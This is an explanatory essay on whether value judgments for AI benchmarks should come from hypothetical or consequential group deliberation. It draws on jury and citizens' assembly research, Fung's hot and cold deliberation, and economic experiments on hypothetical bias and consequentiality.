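# Hypothetical and consequential deliberation as sources of value judgments for AI benchmarks

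## Two ways of asking a group for a value judgment

Hypothetical and consequential deliberation are two ways of obtaining a group's judgment on a question of value by having its members discuss the question and then give a verdict. In hypothetical deliberation, they discuss an invented case and know their verdict will have no effect. In consequential deliberation, their verdict has some chance of affecting a real decision, as a jury's verdict does. Economists and jury researchers have studied the difference for decades. It now also matters to people who test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because some tests need human judgments and some researchers want to get them from groups that have deliberated.

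### Value benchmarks and their human answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios, called benchmark items, that researchers use to score a model's answers. In mathematics or programming, anyone with the skill can check an answer. A value benchmark contains questions about what is fair, harmful or acceptable, which have no answer key, so its makers usually ask people. Researchers then compare the model's answer to each item with the human answer, or the spread of human answers, which is called the reference judgment.

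Most reference judgments come from surveys. Researchers typically adapt a social survey such as the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on beliefs and attitudes, put its questions to a model and compare the replies with the average human reply (Libovický, 2026, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*). *Are We Aligned?* (2025) took its human answers from the published figures of an earlier survey, which had 607 valid responses from a sample matched to the US census and 140 from people who work on AI. Other researchers hire annotators. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three people from a pool of five judged each ethical scenario, and the majority answer, where there was one, became the reference. The paper calls that answer a "pragmatic comparison point" and states that it is not moral truth.

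How researchers summarise the human answers affects the score. Suppose nine people consider an item and six answer "no". A benchmark that keeps only the majority answer marks a model wrong for "yes". One that keeps the spread gives the best score to a model that answers "no" about two-thirds of the time over many samples. The choice of metric also matters, because Libovický found only a weak correlation between two common ones, the mean squared distance between answers and the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). A model can therefore look close to the public on one metric and far from it on the other.

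A value benchmark need not contain human answers. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses 115,000 pairs of prompts that frame opposing sides of public controversies, and a second language model judges whether the tested model keeps the same view across each pair. This measures consistency, so a model with a steady opinion that almost nobody shares would score well. A claim that a model represents what people value still needs evidence from people.

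### Why some researchers want deliberated answers

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people hear information and reasons from one another before giving a judgment. Chwalisz, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets somewhat stricter requirements: careful weighing of options, accurate information, diverse perspectives and a shared framework for reaching the decision.

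According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, ordinary polls record surface impressions of headlines because members of the public have little reason to spend time informing themselves, which social scientists call rational ignorance. The usual explanation is that one person's opinion almost never changes the outcome, so the effort isn't worth it. This explanation attributes the problem to a lack of consequences, but deliberative polling provides briefing papers, time and other people to talk to, which may leave the original incentive unchanged.

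Researchers hope that deliberation will produce better-considered answers and give the results more legitimacy. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) points out that deliberation should also bring out the arguments behind a disagreement, where a survey would give only the percentages. On legitimacy, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites the idea, which it traces to political theorists such as Jürgen Habermas, that a collective decision earns its authority from reasoned exchange. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies that idea to AI, arguing that people who disagree about which way opinion should move can still agree that a balanced discussion is a fair way to move it.

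Critics have long held that discussion favours speakers with more status and information, as Anthis and colleagues note. People may also change their answers to fit in. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged everyday moral cases before and after a treatment. Of roughly 2,700 explanations, the researchers' coding scheme classed 60% as moral conviction and 13% as conformity. The coding of conviction was only moderately reliable, so these proportions are rough, but a deliberated judgment can evidently contain some deference as well as reasoning.

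Jang and colleagues tested whether language models could take the place of citizens, which would make deliberation cheaper. They built agents from the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents matched neither the panel's opening opinions nor how those opinions changed. For now, anyone who wants a deliberated reference judgment has to pay people to deliberate.

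### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The body that deliberates is often a mini-public, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who deliberate on a public question. Mini-publics include citizens' assemblies, citizens' panels and deliberative polls, and *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) observes that each name suggests a different size and duration. Governments use these bodies regularly. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 cases in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, involving more than 80,000 randomly selected citizens.

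A deliberative poll is a survey with a weekend of discussion in the middle. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised it in 1988. Organisers first poll a random sample, then send its members balanced briefing materials and bring them together. The participants talk in small moderated groups, question competing experts and politicians, and answer the original questions again. They need not agree, and the poll reports the distribution of their private opinions before and after. Opinions can shift considerably, as in a 2011 poll on Korean unification, where support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. That figure comes from Stanford's own selection of results, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the briefing from that of the conversation.

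A citizens' assembly lasts longer and ends in a collective decision. Members hear experts and affected groups, may ask for more witnesses or evidence, discuss the options with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. The government then responds. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė reports averages of 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks, based on only six assemblies. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 100 members and considered, among other subjects, the constitutional amendment on abortion. The government called a referendum on the amendment based on the assembly's recommendations.

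### One question in two settings

Consider a single question of value. A user tells an AI assistant that she has been harming herself. May the assistant tell a relative?

In the first setting, researchers pay nine strangers to discuss the question online for half an hour. It is item 3,417 of 5,000. The researchers record the group's verdicts in a data file as the reference judgment, and no assistant treats any user differently as a result. In the second setting, forty people chosen by lottery spend four days on the question, and the company that develops the assistant has promised to consider their recommendation as a rule for its product. The company hasn't promised to adopt it, but the forty have some reason to think their recommendation might one day affect whether a real user's family gets a message.

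Companies already have to answer this question. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one answer, which lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects signs of serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify that contact, and a small trained team reviews the conversation. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice with no chat details. OpenAI says that it developed the feature with guidance from clinicians, researchers and mental health organisations. Because the feature depends on consent given beforehand, it doesn't settle the harder question of what the assistant may do when an adult has nominated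 nobody.

### What else differs between the settings

If the nine strangers voted against telling the relative and the mini-public recommended telling them, the developer's promise would not necessarily explain the disagreement, because the earlier rows of this table list other differences between the two methods.

| | Online panel | Mini-public |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nine, from a pool of paid participants | Forty, by lottery among those who accepted an invitation |
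| Length | Half an hour | Four days over several weekends |
| Information | The text of the item | Briefings, experts, answers to members' own questions |
| Publicity | None | Public materials and report, perhaps press coverage |
| Number of questions | One of 5,000 | One, taken in parts |
| Result | Nine verdicts | A recommendation with conditions and any dissent |
| Consequence | None | The developer will consider it as a rule |

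The most important difference may be what information each group can get. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* instructed annotators to judge each scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances and add no facts. This makes sense if everyone is meant to judge the same case, but it means the nine strangers cannot find out whether the user is seventeen or forty, or whether the relative is the person she is afraid of. A mini-public can ask, and can give a conditional answer such as "yes, if she is in immediate danger and has not named this person as a threat". The two groups may then give different verdicts because they have in effect judged different cases.

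Length also matters, since people need time to learn. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends at least four full days in person for a process meant to produce informed recommendations. Group size matters because of sampling error. If the public were evenly split, the share answering "yes" in a random group of nine would typically miss the true figure by about 17 percentage points, even before any discussion. In a group of 226, the average for the deliberative polls in Česnulaitytė's data, it would typically miss by about 3 points.

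Recruitment is harder to separate from the consequence. Česnulaitytė describes the usual lottery, in which organisers send 10,000 to 20,000 invitations, often signed by the public authority that commissioned the process, and then draw a balanced group from those who accept. Few people accept. For British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform, the government wrote to 23,034 people, and 1,715 of them, about 7%, volunteered. Anyone who gives up several weekends after such a letter probably cares about the subject or believes that the authority will listen. The promise of influence may therefore shape the group before its first meeting, whereas the online panel attracts people who want paid work. Publicity is also hard to separate from the consequence. Journalists cover an assembly partly because its recommendations could matter, and members who expect to see their decision in the news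 may choose differently as a result.

The number of questions limits how much deliberation each one can get. Nine people discussing an item for half an hour spend four and a half hours between them, so 5,000 items would take 22,500 hours. The average citizens' assembly in Česnulaitytė's table uses about 1,700 person-days, or some 13,500 hours at eight hours a day, so the whole benchmark would take less time than two assemblies. Deliberative polls use less time per question because one poll covers many proposals, but Hewitt and colleagues obtained only 65 proposals from four of the largest American polls, which had 2,460 participants in total. A benchmark with thousands of deliberated items will almost certainly consist of short discussions among small groups, and participants who have already worked through dozens of dilemmas may give the next one less thought.

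### Effort and verdict

These differences aside, two questions remain about the consequence itself. Does the prospect of affecting a real decision change how much people read, how long they argue and how carefully they weigh the other side? And does it change their verdict?

Believing that a decision will have real consequences can change how carefully people deliberate without changing what they decide, and vice versa. Forty people who believe that a rule may follow might prepare far more thoroughly than people who believe nothing will, and still settle on the same answer. A benchmark that records only majority answers would then lose little by using invented cases, but one that records the spread could still be inaccurate, because careless answers scatter and make a public look more divided than it is. People might also work equally hard in both conditions and decide differently, because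 it is easier to say that an invented user's mother has a right to know than to say so when the rule could apply to one's own daughter. In that case, extra care from the panel would not fix the reference judgment, since the participants would be answering the invented question carefully and the benchmark's users would be reading it as an answer to the real one.

A clean test would draw two groups from the same pool, give both the same briefing, the same item and half an hour, and vary only the sentence that tells them what the developer will do with their answer.

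## What it means for a deliberation to have consequences

A group may expect different consequences depending on what the developer says it will do with the group's answer. If the developer says, "We may adopt your recommendation as a rule", participants learn that their answer might affect other people, and that the rule might apply to them if they use the assistant. Saying "We will publish your reasons under your names" doesn't affect the rule, but it gives them cause to think about what readers will make of their reasons. People often call all of these "stakes", so two experiments on the effect of stakes may have changed quite different things.

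### Five meanings of "stakes"

- An effect on other people: the decision changes something for someone outside the group. If the company lets its assistant tell a relative about self-harm, some user's mother will get a message.
- A personal stake: the participant gains or loses by the decision. A participant whose own daughter uses the assistant has one.
- Accountability: the participant expects to have to justify her judgment to others, such as the other members, the press or an organisation that sent her.
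- Payment that depends on the answer: for example, a bonus for agreeing with the majority. A flat fee doesn't count, because the participant gets it whatever she says.
- Believed influence, or perceived consequentiality: the participant thinks that her answer can affect a real decision. She may be wrong in either direction.

Effects on other people and personal stakes both depend on the decision, so they motivate a participant only to the extent that she believes she can influence it. She must believe both that the group can sway the developer and that she can sway the group. In a panel of nine that decides by majority, her vote decides the outcome only when the other eight split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, this happens about 27% of the time. If she also thinks the developer follows its panels one time in ten, her vote has less than a 3% chance of changing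 the rule, although she may also win over other members during discussion.

Researchers can hold participants accountable and pay them even when no real decision is at stake. Nine strangers discussing an invented user can still have to defend their answers to each other, and researchers can still offer them a bonus. This matters for benchmarks because researchers could ask for written reasons on every item in a 5,000-item benchmark, whereas no company is going to consult the public on 5,000 rules. Payment is harder to use well because value items have no answer key, so researchers would have to pay for agreement with other people instead of correct answers. A participant who wants that bonus should guess what the others will say, which is a different task from judging the case.

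### Four hard cases

| | Effect on other people | Personal stake | Accountability | Payment that depends on the answer | Believed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A juror in a criminal trial | Large | None | To the other jurors | None | High |
| A resident voting on a road past her house | Some | Large | None if the ballot is secret | None | Depends on the number of voters |
| A member of an assembly whose report the government shelves | None in the end | Depends on the subject | To other members, perhaps the press | None | Often high at the time |
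| An annotator who does not know that her labels train a deployed model | Possibly large | Usually none | Little | Sometimes, if the client rejects unusual answers | None |

A decision can greatly affect other people without affecting the person who makes it. A juror's verdict, for example, may send a stranger to prison, but the juror goes home either way. Courts excuse people who have an interest in the case so that jurors have no personal stake in the verdict. A juror may badly want the trial to end, but that gives her a reason to finish quickly, whichever verdict she favours.

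The road could greatly affect the resident's sleep and the price of her house, and it also affects drivers and neighbours. The word "stakeholder" blurs this case because it can cover both people who influence a decision and people affected by it. *Stakeholder and Citizen Roles in Public Deliberation* (Kahane, Loptson and colleagues, 2013) traces the word to management research, where a 1984 definition covers anyone who "can affect or is affected by" an organisation's objectives. The paper uses the word more narrowly, for someone who represents an organised group, while accepting that ordinary citizens have stakes too. In this usage, the resident is a citizen when she votes for herself and a stakeholder when she speaks for the residents' association, where she must also answer to its members. Even as a private voter, she can approach the question in more than one role. *Changing Hats*, by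 Involve, a British organisation that runs public dialogues, raises the question of which "hat" people wear when they deliberate, such as resident, taxpayer or parent, and whether discussion leads them to look beyond their own interests.

If ministers were undecided while the assembly behind the shelved report met, its members had some chance of affecting the decision, so their deliberation was consequential even though nothing came of it. If ministers had already decided to ignore the report, the members had no chance, but they would have worked in the same way as long as they didn't know this. The government's record on assembly reports matters more for the next assembly, whose members may have heard what happened to the last assembly's report.

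The annotator is in the opposite position. Her labels may change how a model answers many people, but she believes they will change nothing outside the study. The item is therefore hypothetical for her, but it is also consequential, because her answer has a real chance of affecting a decision. The same can be true for the nine strangers. If developers adjust their models to score well on the benchmark, the reference judgments will affect users whom the panel was told were invented. Researchers who know this may happen could tell participants, which would truthfully increase the influence participants believe they have, with little effort.

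### Hot and cold deliberation

People who design public deliberations have long argued about whether participants should have much at stake. Fung (2003), in *Recipes for Public Spheres*, lists eight choices for anyone who creates a mini-public, with stakes and empowerment as separate items. Deliberation is "cold" when participants have little at stake and "hot" when they have a lot. A mini-public is empowered when its results influence public decisions.

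The case for cold deliberation is that people with little at stake start without fixed positions and listen with an open mind. Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, leans toward hot deliberation. He expects it to attract more people, hold them for longer and draw more effort from them, which should make the discussion more thorough and inventive. He also expects participants to push harder for the results afterwards. He presents this as a judgment and says he knew of no evidence comparing the two.

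Fung gives reasons for and against empowering participants. Real power gives people a reason to turn up, and they may take the discussion more seriously if it has tangible consequences. Empowerment also makes sense where officials don't answer to the public. But if the participants have no rightful claim to decide the matter, giving them power amounts to private capture of a public decision. Even if they do have a claim, they may deliberate so badly, or the issue may be so important, that their influence would make policy worse. Since power usually raises what participants have at stake, Fung also counts every reason for cold deliberation, in which participants have little at stake, as a reason against empowerment.

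The two choices can still vary independently. Fung regards deliberative polls as low in stakes and not highly empowered. Juries are cold but powerful, because a court acts on their decisions even though, as he remarks in a footnote, serving has few consequences for the jurors. Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help set city spending, is both hot and empowered. A meeting of angry residents about a road is hot but has no power if the council has already signed the contract.

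Two features of Fung's account make it harder to apply to benchmarks. First, his "stakes" include deeply held beliefs and interest in a public controversy as well as welfare. A devout member of an assembly on abortion may gain nothing personally from either outcome and still have high stakes in Fung's sense, and she would probably care just as much about an invented case. Second, when Fung turns from design to the quality of discussion, he uses "hot" for deliberation that both has high stakes and affects public power, so his predictions there don't separate the effects of the two.

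Those predictions are still useful because they separate two kinds of quality. Deliberation is rational, in Fung's sense, when it helps people pursue their own ends, alone or together, by pooling information and solving problems. It is reasonable when they respect one another's claims and hold back their own interests, as when someone drops the proposal that suits him best because others are needier. Fung expects hot deliberation to be more rational, since people with something to lose have more reason to work out which position fits their interests and values. He expects cold deliberation to be more reasonable, except in groups that can't act unless they agree, where high stakes may force people to compromise. He presents these predictions as working hypotheses, and he chose his five cases for their variety, so the cases can't confirm them.

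The phrase "human values" covers both what people value and what a fair-minded person would accept, so a benchmark's makers would have to decide which of these the reference judgment should record. Rationality in this sense is more relevant to the first, because it brings people's answers into line with their own values. Reasonableness matters more for the second.

Fung also expects stakes and power to change who takes part. Better-off and better-educated people usually dominate voluntary meetings, but the poor may come in greater numbers than the rich when the subject is crime or sewers in a poor neighbourhood and residents expect results.

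### Careful thought and taking sides

*Does Deliberative Democracy Work?* (Ryfe, 2005) reviews research on political psychology, small groups and public opinion, and finds that deliberation is a difficult and relatively rare form of communication, with obstacles to reflection at every step. Ryfe names accountability, high stakes and diversity as conditions that prompt people to think carefully. Diversity isn't a consequence, and a lottery can produce a diverse group even if it discusses only invented cases. Accountability doesn't require a real decision either. So only high stakes seem impossible for a benchmark panel, and even these are partly possible if "stakes" includes strong convictions about the subject.

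Studies of who deliberates give a less favourable picture of stakes. Hendriks, Dryzek and Hunold (2007), in *Turning up the Heat*, used German cases to compare forums of partisans, such as representatives of interested organisations, with forums of lay citizens who had no declared side. The lay forums did well on deliberative capacity but could fall short on policy impact and on legitimacy in the eyes of outsiders. Hendriks and colleagues had expected the partisan forums to do better on both, but found that these could run into serious trouble there too. The comparison supports the idea that people without a side deliberate better, but it can't show that a lack of personal stake is the reason. Besides belonging to organisations that may gain or lose, partisans have to answer to those organisations, and they arrive knowing the subject and with their minds largely made up.

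Landwehr and Holzinger draw a similar contrast in theory. They treat the consensus conference, in which lay people question experts and write a joint report, as the setting most favourable to people changing their preferences, and a parliament's plenary debate as the least favourable. Accountability may make legislators less open-minded. A legislator who changes her mind has to explain herself to a party that has already taken a position, whereas a lay member answers only to other lay members. Whether accountability prompts careful thought probably depends on whether people already know their audience's view.

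Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, argues in Cato Unbound's *Partisanship and Deliberation* (2009) that a deliberation without partisans would leave out a large part of the electorate, along with the passions and well-developed arguments they bring. A benchmark panel that excluded everyone who cares about abortion might discuss the issue calmly, but its verdict would no longer represent the public.

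### The argument that hypothetical verdicts are worse

Critics of hypothetical deliberation can reason as follows:

1. People who judge a hypothetical item believe that their answer will affect no real decision.
2. People who believe this read, listen and argue less carefully.
3. Less careful deliberation produces worse judgments.

The starting premise is true of hypothetical items by definition, but not of every benchmark item. Participants may suspect that an AI company will use their answers, and members of a real assembly may privately expect the government to ignore theirs. The relevant evidence is about these beliefs. Economists have asked survey respondents whether they thought their answers would count, and what governments have done with assembly reports indicates how much confidence members should have.

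The premise that people take more care when their decision has consequences is more doubtful, because they have other reasons to try even when nothing depends on the outcome. They may find the case interesting, feel an obligation to the researchers, or not want to look foolish in front of strangers. Experiments that vary accountability or payment test whether such reasons are enough. Real consequences may also have less effect in a group, since each member can leave the hard thinking to the others.

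Extra care doesn't always improve a judgment either. A participant who expects to defend her view may put the effort into finding better arguments for what she already thought. On a value item, it isn't obvious what would make a careless answer worse, since there is no correct answer. A workable meaning is that a careless answer is less stable, so the person would change it if the wording changed slightly, or if she had another hour and heard the other side. Comparisons between real juries and mock juries, whose members know their verdict won't affect a defendant, bear on the last two premises together. They are especially useful because neither kind of juror has a personal stake, so self-interest can't explain a difference between them.

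### The argument that hypothetical verdicts are better

Defenders of hypothetical deliberation can start from the same lack of consequences and reach the opposite conclusion:

1. People who judge a hypothetical item gain and lose nothing by the verdict.
2. People with nothing to gain or lose give less weight to their own interests.
3. Judgments that give less weight to the judge's own interests are more impartial.
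4. More impartial judgments make better reference judgments.

People deliberating about an invented user have nothing to gain from their verdict, but neither do jurors, who decide real cases. This lack of personal interest is therefore a reason to prefer hypothetical items only over real decisions in which the participants have an interest.

Removing the stakes from a decision may also fail to remove self-interest. The parent of a teenager can judge an invented user as if she were his own child, perhaps without noticing. A generous answer isn't necessarily impartial either, because generosity requires no sacrifice when the case is invented. If a father would accept a rule for an invented user but not for his own daughter, his first answer might be his fair-minded view, free of a parent's panic, or he might never have considered its consequences. Experiments that give people the same moral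 choice with real and with invented outcomes are relevant to whether removing the stakes removes self-interest, but they show only that the answers differ, not which answer is better.

In *Practice–Thought–Practice*, the political theorist Mansbridge raises a more fundamental objection to the argument. She thinks the overall good of the group should usually guide public deliberation, but that people can't settle a conflict justly unless they know and can state what they themselves want. Her example is a couple with one job offer in Chicago and another in Boston. If both think it selfish to mention their careers, they may argue only about what is good for the children, with all the feeling about their careers that they won't admit to. One of them may then give up a job without compensation or even acknowledgement. On this view, a fair decision requires information about people's self-interest,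 and less powerful people lose most when they feel they must keep quiet about theirs.

When a panel of nine deliberates on an invented case, such as whether to message the mother of a user who has harmed herself, nobody can speak from experience unless a member happens to have been in a similar position and chooses to say so. The panel can be impartial between the user and her mother, but it has to guess what each of them needs. A defender of hypothetical items could reply that briefings and testimony can fill this gap without giving anyone a stake in the result. This is a good reply for a single question, but preparing briefings and testimony for 5,000 items is expensive.

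Whether the final premise holds depends on what the benchmark is for, and no experiment can settle it. A developer who wants rules that people would accept as fair has reason to prefer impartial judgments. A researcher who wants to know what the public values should also record the interests people bring with them.

### Both effects at once

The critics' argument depends on whether people believe their answer will influence the decision, and the defenders' argument depends on whether people have a personal stake in it, so both can be right. People might take more care when they think their answer counts, and also favour themselves when the decision affects them.

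In that case, a simple comparison of consequential and hypothetical deliberation could miss both effects. Suppose that, after careful and impartial thought, 80% of people would say "no" to some item. In a hypothetical panel, one person in five answers at random, so the share saying "no" falls to 74%. In a consequential panel, everyone takes care, but six people in every hundred switch from "no" to "yes" because the rule might apply to their own families, which also gives 74%. The researchers would find no difference and might conclude that hypothetical items are good enough, although both panels are six points too low.

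The juror avoids both problems because she believes that the verdict counts and has nothing to gain from it. It is hard to recreate her position for an AI system that much of the public uses. A rule about when an assistant may contact a relative could apply to almost anyone on the panel, so giving members more influence over the rule will usually give them a larger personal stake in it too. Organisers could avoid this by asking people in one country to set the rule for a product sold only in another, but those people would then have power over a decision in which they have no rightful say, which is one of Fung's reasons for not empowering a mini-public.

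## Whether a small chance of influence is enough for truthful answers

A company that can't adopt thousands of rules could still truthfully tell participants that it may act on some of their verdicts. Economists have tested whether such a chance of influence changes people's answers, mostly by asking what they would pay for things like cleaner rivers. Their leading theory implies that any chance above zero gives people a reason to answer truthfully. But the smaller the chance, the less reason people have to think hard about their answers.

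### What people say they would pay

Governments sometimes need to know how much the public values something that nobody sells, such as an unpolluted coast. In a contingent valuation survey, economists describe a programme, state what it would cost each household and ask people how they would vote. Respondents usually pay nothing, so researchers worry about hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. This worry became urgent after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill because lawyers had to put a price on cleaning up the oil and protecting Alaskan wildlife (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*).

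Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, combined the results of 131 studies. Crane reports that, on average, people said they would spend about twice as much as they spent when the choice was real. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 comparisons from 87 studies and found a mean ratio of hypothetical to real values of 2.11, but a median of only 1.41. A minority of very large overstatements pulls the mean up. In a typical comparison, people overstate by about 40%.

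Researchers have tried to reduce the bias by warning respondents that people tend to overstate, asking them afterwards how certain they are, or stressing that the survey matters. Penn and Hu found that all three methods work, and Crane puts the reductions at 41%, 99% and 95% respectively. The 95% reduction may not be good evidence for telling people that their answers count, because Crane describes that method as emphasising the importance and value of honest responses. This might work by appealing to people's conscience without changing what they believe about their influence. The evidence was also thin, since only 17 of the observations that Atozou and colleagues collected came from surveys with an explicit question about consequences.

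### Why any chance of influence favours the truth

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, applied standard economic theory to survey answers. They call a question consequential if the respondent cares about the outcome and believes their answer may affect it. In the simplest case, a single yes-or-no question, the argument needs only three quantities.

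Nine people vote by secret ballot on a proposal, and the majority wins. Let *p* be the chance that the decision-maker follows the vote; otherwise, the decision-maker does whatever it would have done anyway. Let *q* be the chance that one member's own vote decides the result, which was about 27% in the earlier example of a panel of nine. Let *v* be what the proposal is worth to her after she has paid her share, which is positive if the proposal would leave her better off and negative if it would leave her worse off. Her vote matters only if it decides the result and the decision-maker follows the panel, so voting "yes" instead of "no" changes her expected benefit by

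*p* × *q* × *v*

If the proposal is worth $14 to her and costs her $10, *v* is $4. With *q* at 27%, a "yes" gains her $1.09 when the vote is binding, 11 cents when *p* is one in ten and 1 cent when it is one in a hundred. For a member who values the same proposal at $7, *v* is minus $3, and a "yes" costs him 82 cents, 8 cents or just under 1 cent. Changing *p* affects the size of the gain or loss but not its sign, so both members do best by answering truthfully whenever *p* is above zero.

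At *p* = 0, the product is zero for both of them. Economists call a question incentive compatible if a truthful answer serves the respondent at least as well as any other. A question without consequences meets that definition trivially, because a lie or a coin toss serves her equally well. The theory therefore gives no basis for predicting such answers. People may say "yes" to please the researcher or "no" to protest against taxes.

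*Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004), an early draft of the main experimental test, extends the result to votes by a random sample of the population. The result also holds when the decision-maker applies no fixed threshold, provided that more "yes" votes never make adoption less likely and sometimes make it more likely. Members of an advisory panel can therefore have the same reason to answer honestly as members of a binding one.

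A small chance of influence is enough for truthful answers only under strict conditions, which many ordinary surveys break. Payment must be compulsory for everyone if the proposal passes. In a survey about voluntary donations, a respondent who likes the cause may say "yes" to encourage a fundraising drive and then leave the giving to others. The answer must also affect nothing except the proposal, and the question must offer only two options. With three, a respondent may do better by choosing her second favourite to stop the option she likes least.

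Many value items allow answers other than yes or no, such as a rating from 1 to 5. Suppose a developer acts on the average rating. Someone whose honest rating is 4, and who expects the others to choose 2, does best by answering 5, because that moves the average closest to 4. For such an item, telling participants that their ratings count gives some of them a new reason to exaggerate.

### Why careful thought needs a larger chance

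The same reasoning gives a different result for effort, because thinking takes time. The woman who values the proposal at $4 after costs may be averaging over things she doesn't know. Suppose she sees a three-in-four chance that it would leave her $12 better off and a one-in-four chance that it would leave her $20 worse off, and the briefing would tell her which is true. If she skips the briefing, she votes "yes" and gains $4 on average when her vote decides. If she reads it, she votes "yes" only when the proposal is good for her and gains $9 on average. Reading is therefore worth $5 to her if her vote decides and the decision-maker follows it, and nothing otherwise. If reading takes 50 cents' worth of her time, it is worthwhile only if the chance of both is above 10%.

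| Chance that the decision-maker follows the vote | Gain from voting "yes" instead of "no" | Gain from reading the briefing first | Does reading repay 50 cents of her time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.09 | $1.37 | Yes |
| 10% | 11 cents | 14 cents | No |
| 1% | 1 cent | 1 cent | No |
| 0% | Nothing | Nothing | No |

In general, careful thought is worthwhile only if *p* times *q* times the improvement she expects in her decision exceeds its cost. Here, *p* has to be above about 37%. An honest answer takes no more time than a dishonest one, so even a gain of 1 cent is enough to favour it.

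A binding vote doesn't guarantee effort either. Among 1,001 evenly divided voters, one person's vote decides the outcome about 2.5% of the time, so reading the briefing would gain her only 13 cents on average. Deliberative polls are meant to counter this rational ignorance. Unless other motives lead them to deliberate, panelists with a small chance of influence would give honest first impressions rather than the considered judgments researchers are paying for.

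### A vote on a baseball ticket

Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, report a field experiment whose results agree with the theory. The 2004 draft describes a vote at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona. The researchers recruited more than 400 visitors and paid each of them $10 to take part. The visitors voted in groups on whether everyone in the room would pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the 1996 game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. Almost nobody had seen such a stub before. If more than half of a group voted "yes", everyone in it had to pay, including those who had voted "no".

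Some groups knew a majority "yes" was binding. For others, the researchers rolled a ten-sided die after a "yes" majority to decide whether it counted. One set of participants knew the vote was hypothetical. Two further sets had a different incentive, because everyone got the stub for free if a "yes" majority turned out not to be binding.

| What a "yes" majority would lead to | Voters | Share voting "yes" |
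|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays and gets a stub | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% chance of the same | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% chance of the same | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% chance of the same | 50 | 44.0% |
| Nothing | 58 | 60.3% |
| 80% chance of paying, 20% chance of a free stub | 55 | 58.2% |
| 20% chance of paying, 80% chance of a free stub | 49 | 71.4% |

The share voting "yes" was nearly the same at a 20% chance as at certainty, but about 15 points higher when the chance was zero. Economists call this a knife-edge result, because behaviour changes only at zero. In the free-stub groups, people did respond when the incentive favoured an untruthful answer. A man who values the stub at $7 should reject it at $10. But if a "yes" majority gives him a 20% chance of paying and an 80% chance of getting the stub free, it is worth $5 to him on average, so he should vote for it. If the chance of paying is 80%, it costs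 him $1 on average, so he should vote against it.

The hypothetical answers also varied more in ways that the voters' age, income and occupation as dealers didn't explain. This unexplained variation was larger when a vote had no chance of counting, but it didn't differ measurably among the groups whose vote might count. Under the effort calculation, it should have grown gradually as the chance fell. Carson and colleagues suggest that it didn't because the choice was so simple, and they warn that the result may not carry over to surveys that leave respondents to fill in missing details. A dilemma about self-harm and privacy leaves out far more details than an offer of a ticket stub does.

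The evidence that votes stay the same at every chance above zero is weaker than the table suggests. With 50 people in the 20% group and 96 in the binding group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 17 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference as large as the one it found at zero. The result is compatible with the theory, but also with a moderate drift in votes as the chance of influence falls.

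In an earlier experiment, which the 2004 draft discusses, Cummings and Taylor (1998) did find that support rose as a vote became less likely to bind. They asked groups in Atlanta to vote on paying for booklets that would warn poor people in New Mexico about an environmental hazard. Carson and colleagues suspect that the participants thought someone else might pay for the booklets, which would break the condition that the vote affects nothing but the proposal. Voters may also have wanted to side with the poor whatever happened, since the booklets were a charitable cause and the ticket stub wasn't.

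### A survey beside a real referendum

Laboratory votes don't show how people treat an ordinary questionnaire that states no probability. In November 2010, the town of Middleborough, Massachusetts, held a binding referendum on raising property taxes to pay for open space, recreation and water supply protection. Before the vote, Vossler and Watson, in *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, mailed a survey to 2,000 registered voters. It asked how they would vote on the same proposal and how far they believed the survey votes would be taken into account, on a scale from 1 ("not taken into account") to 5 ("definitely taken into account"). The referendum had received little publicity, and only 6% of those who received the first wave of questionnaires said they knew it was coming.

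In the referendum, 53.5% of voters said "yes", compared with 50.7% in the survey, but the survey figure combined two very different groups. Among respondents who thought the survey had at least some chance of being taken into account, 57.4% said "yes", and their answers didn't differ significantly from the real vote in any of the town's six precincts. Among the fifth who gave this chance the lowest rating, only 25.6% said "yes". Vossler and Watson tried other ways of grouping the ratings and found a clear division between the people who gave the lowest rating and everybody else, as the theory predicts.

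Removing the consequences raised support in Tucson, but in Middleborough the people who saw no consequences gave less support. Because even the direction of the error depends on the question and the people, researchers can't correct hypothetical answers by scaling them down by a standard factor.

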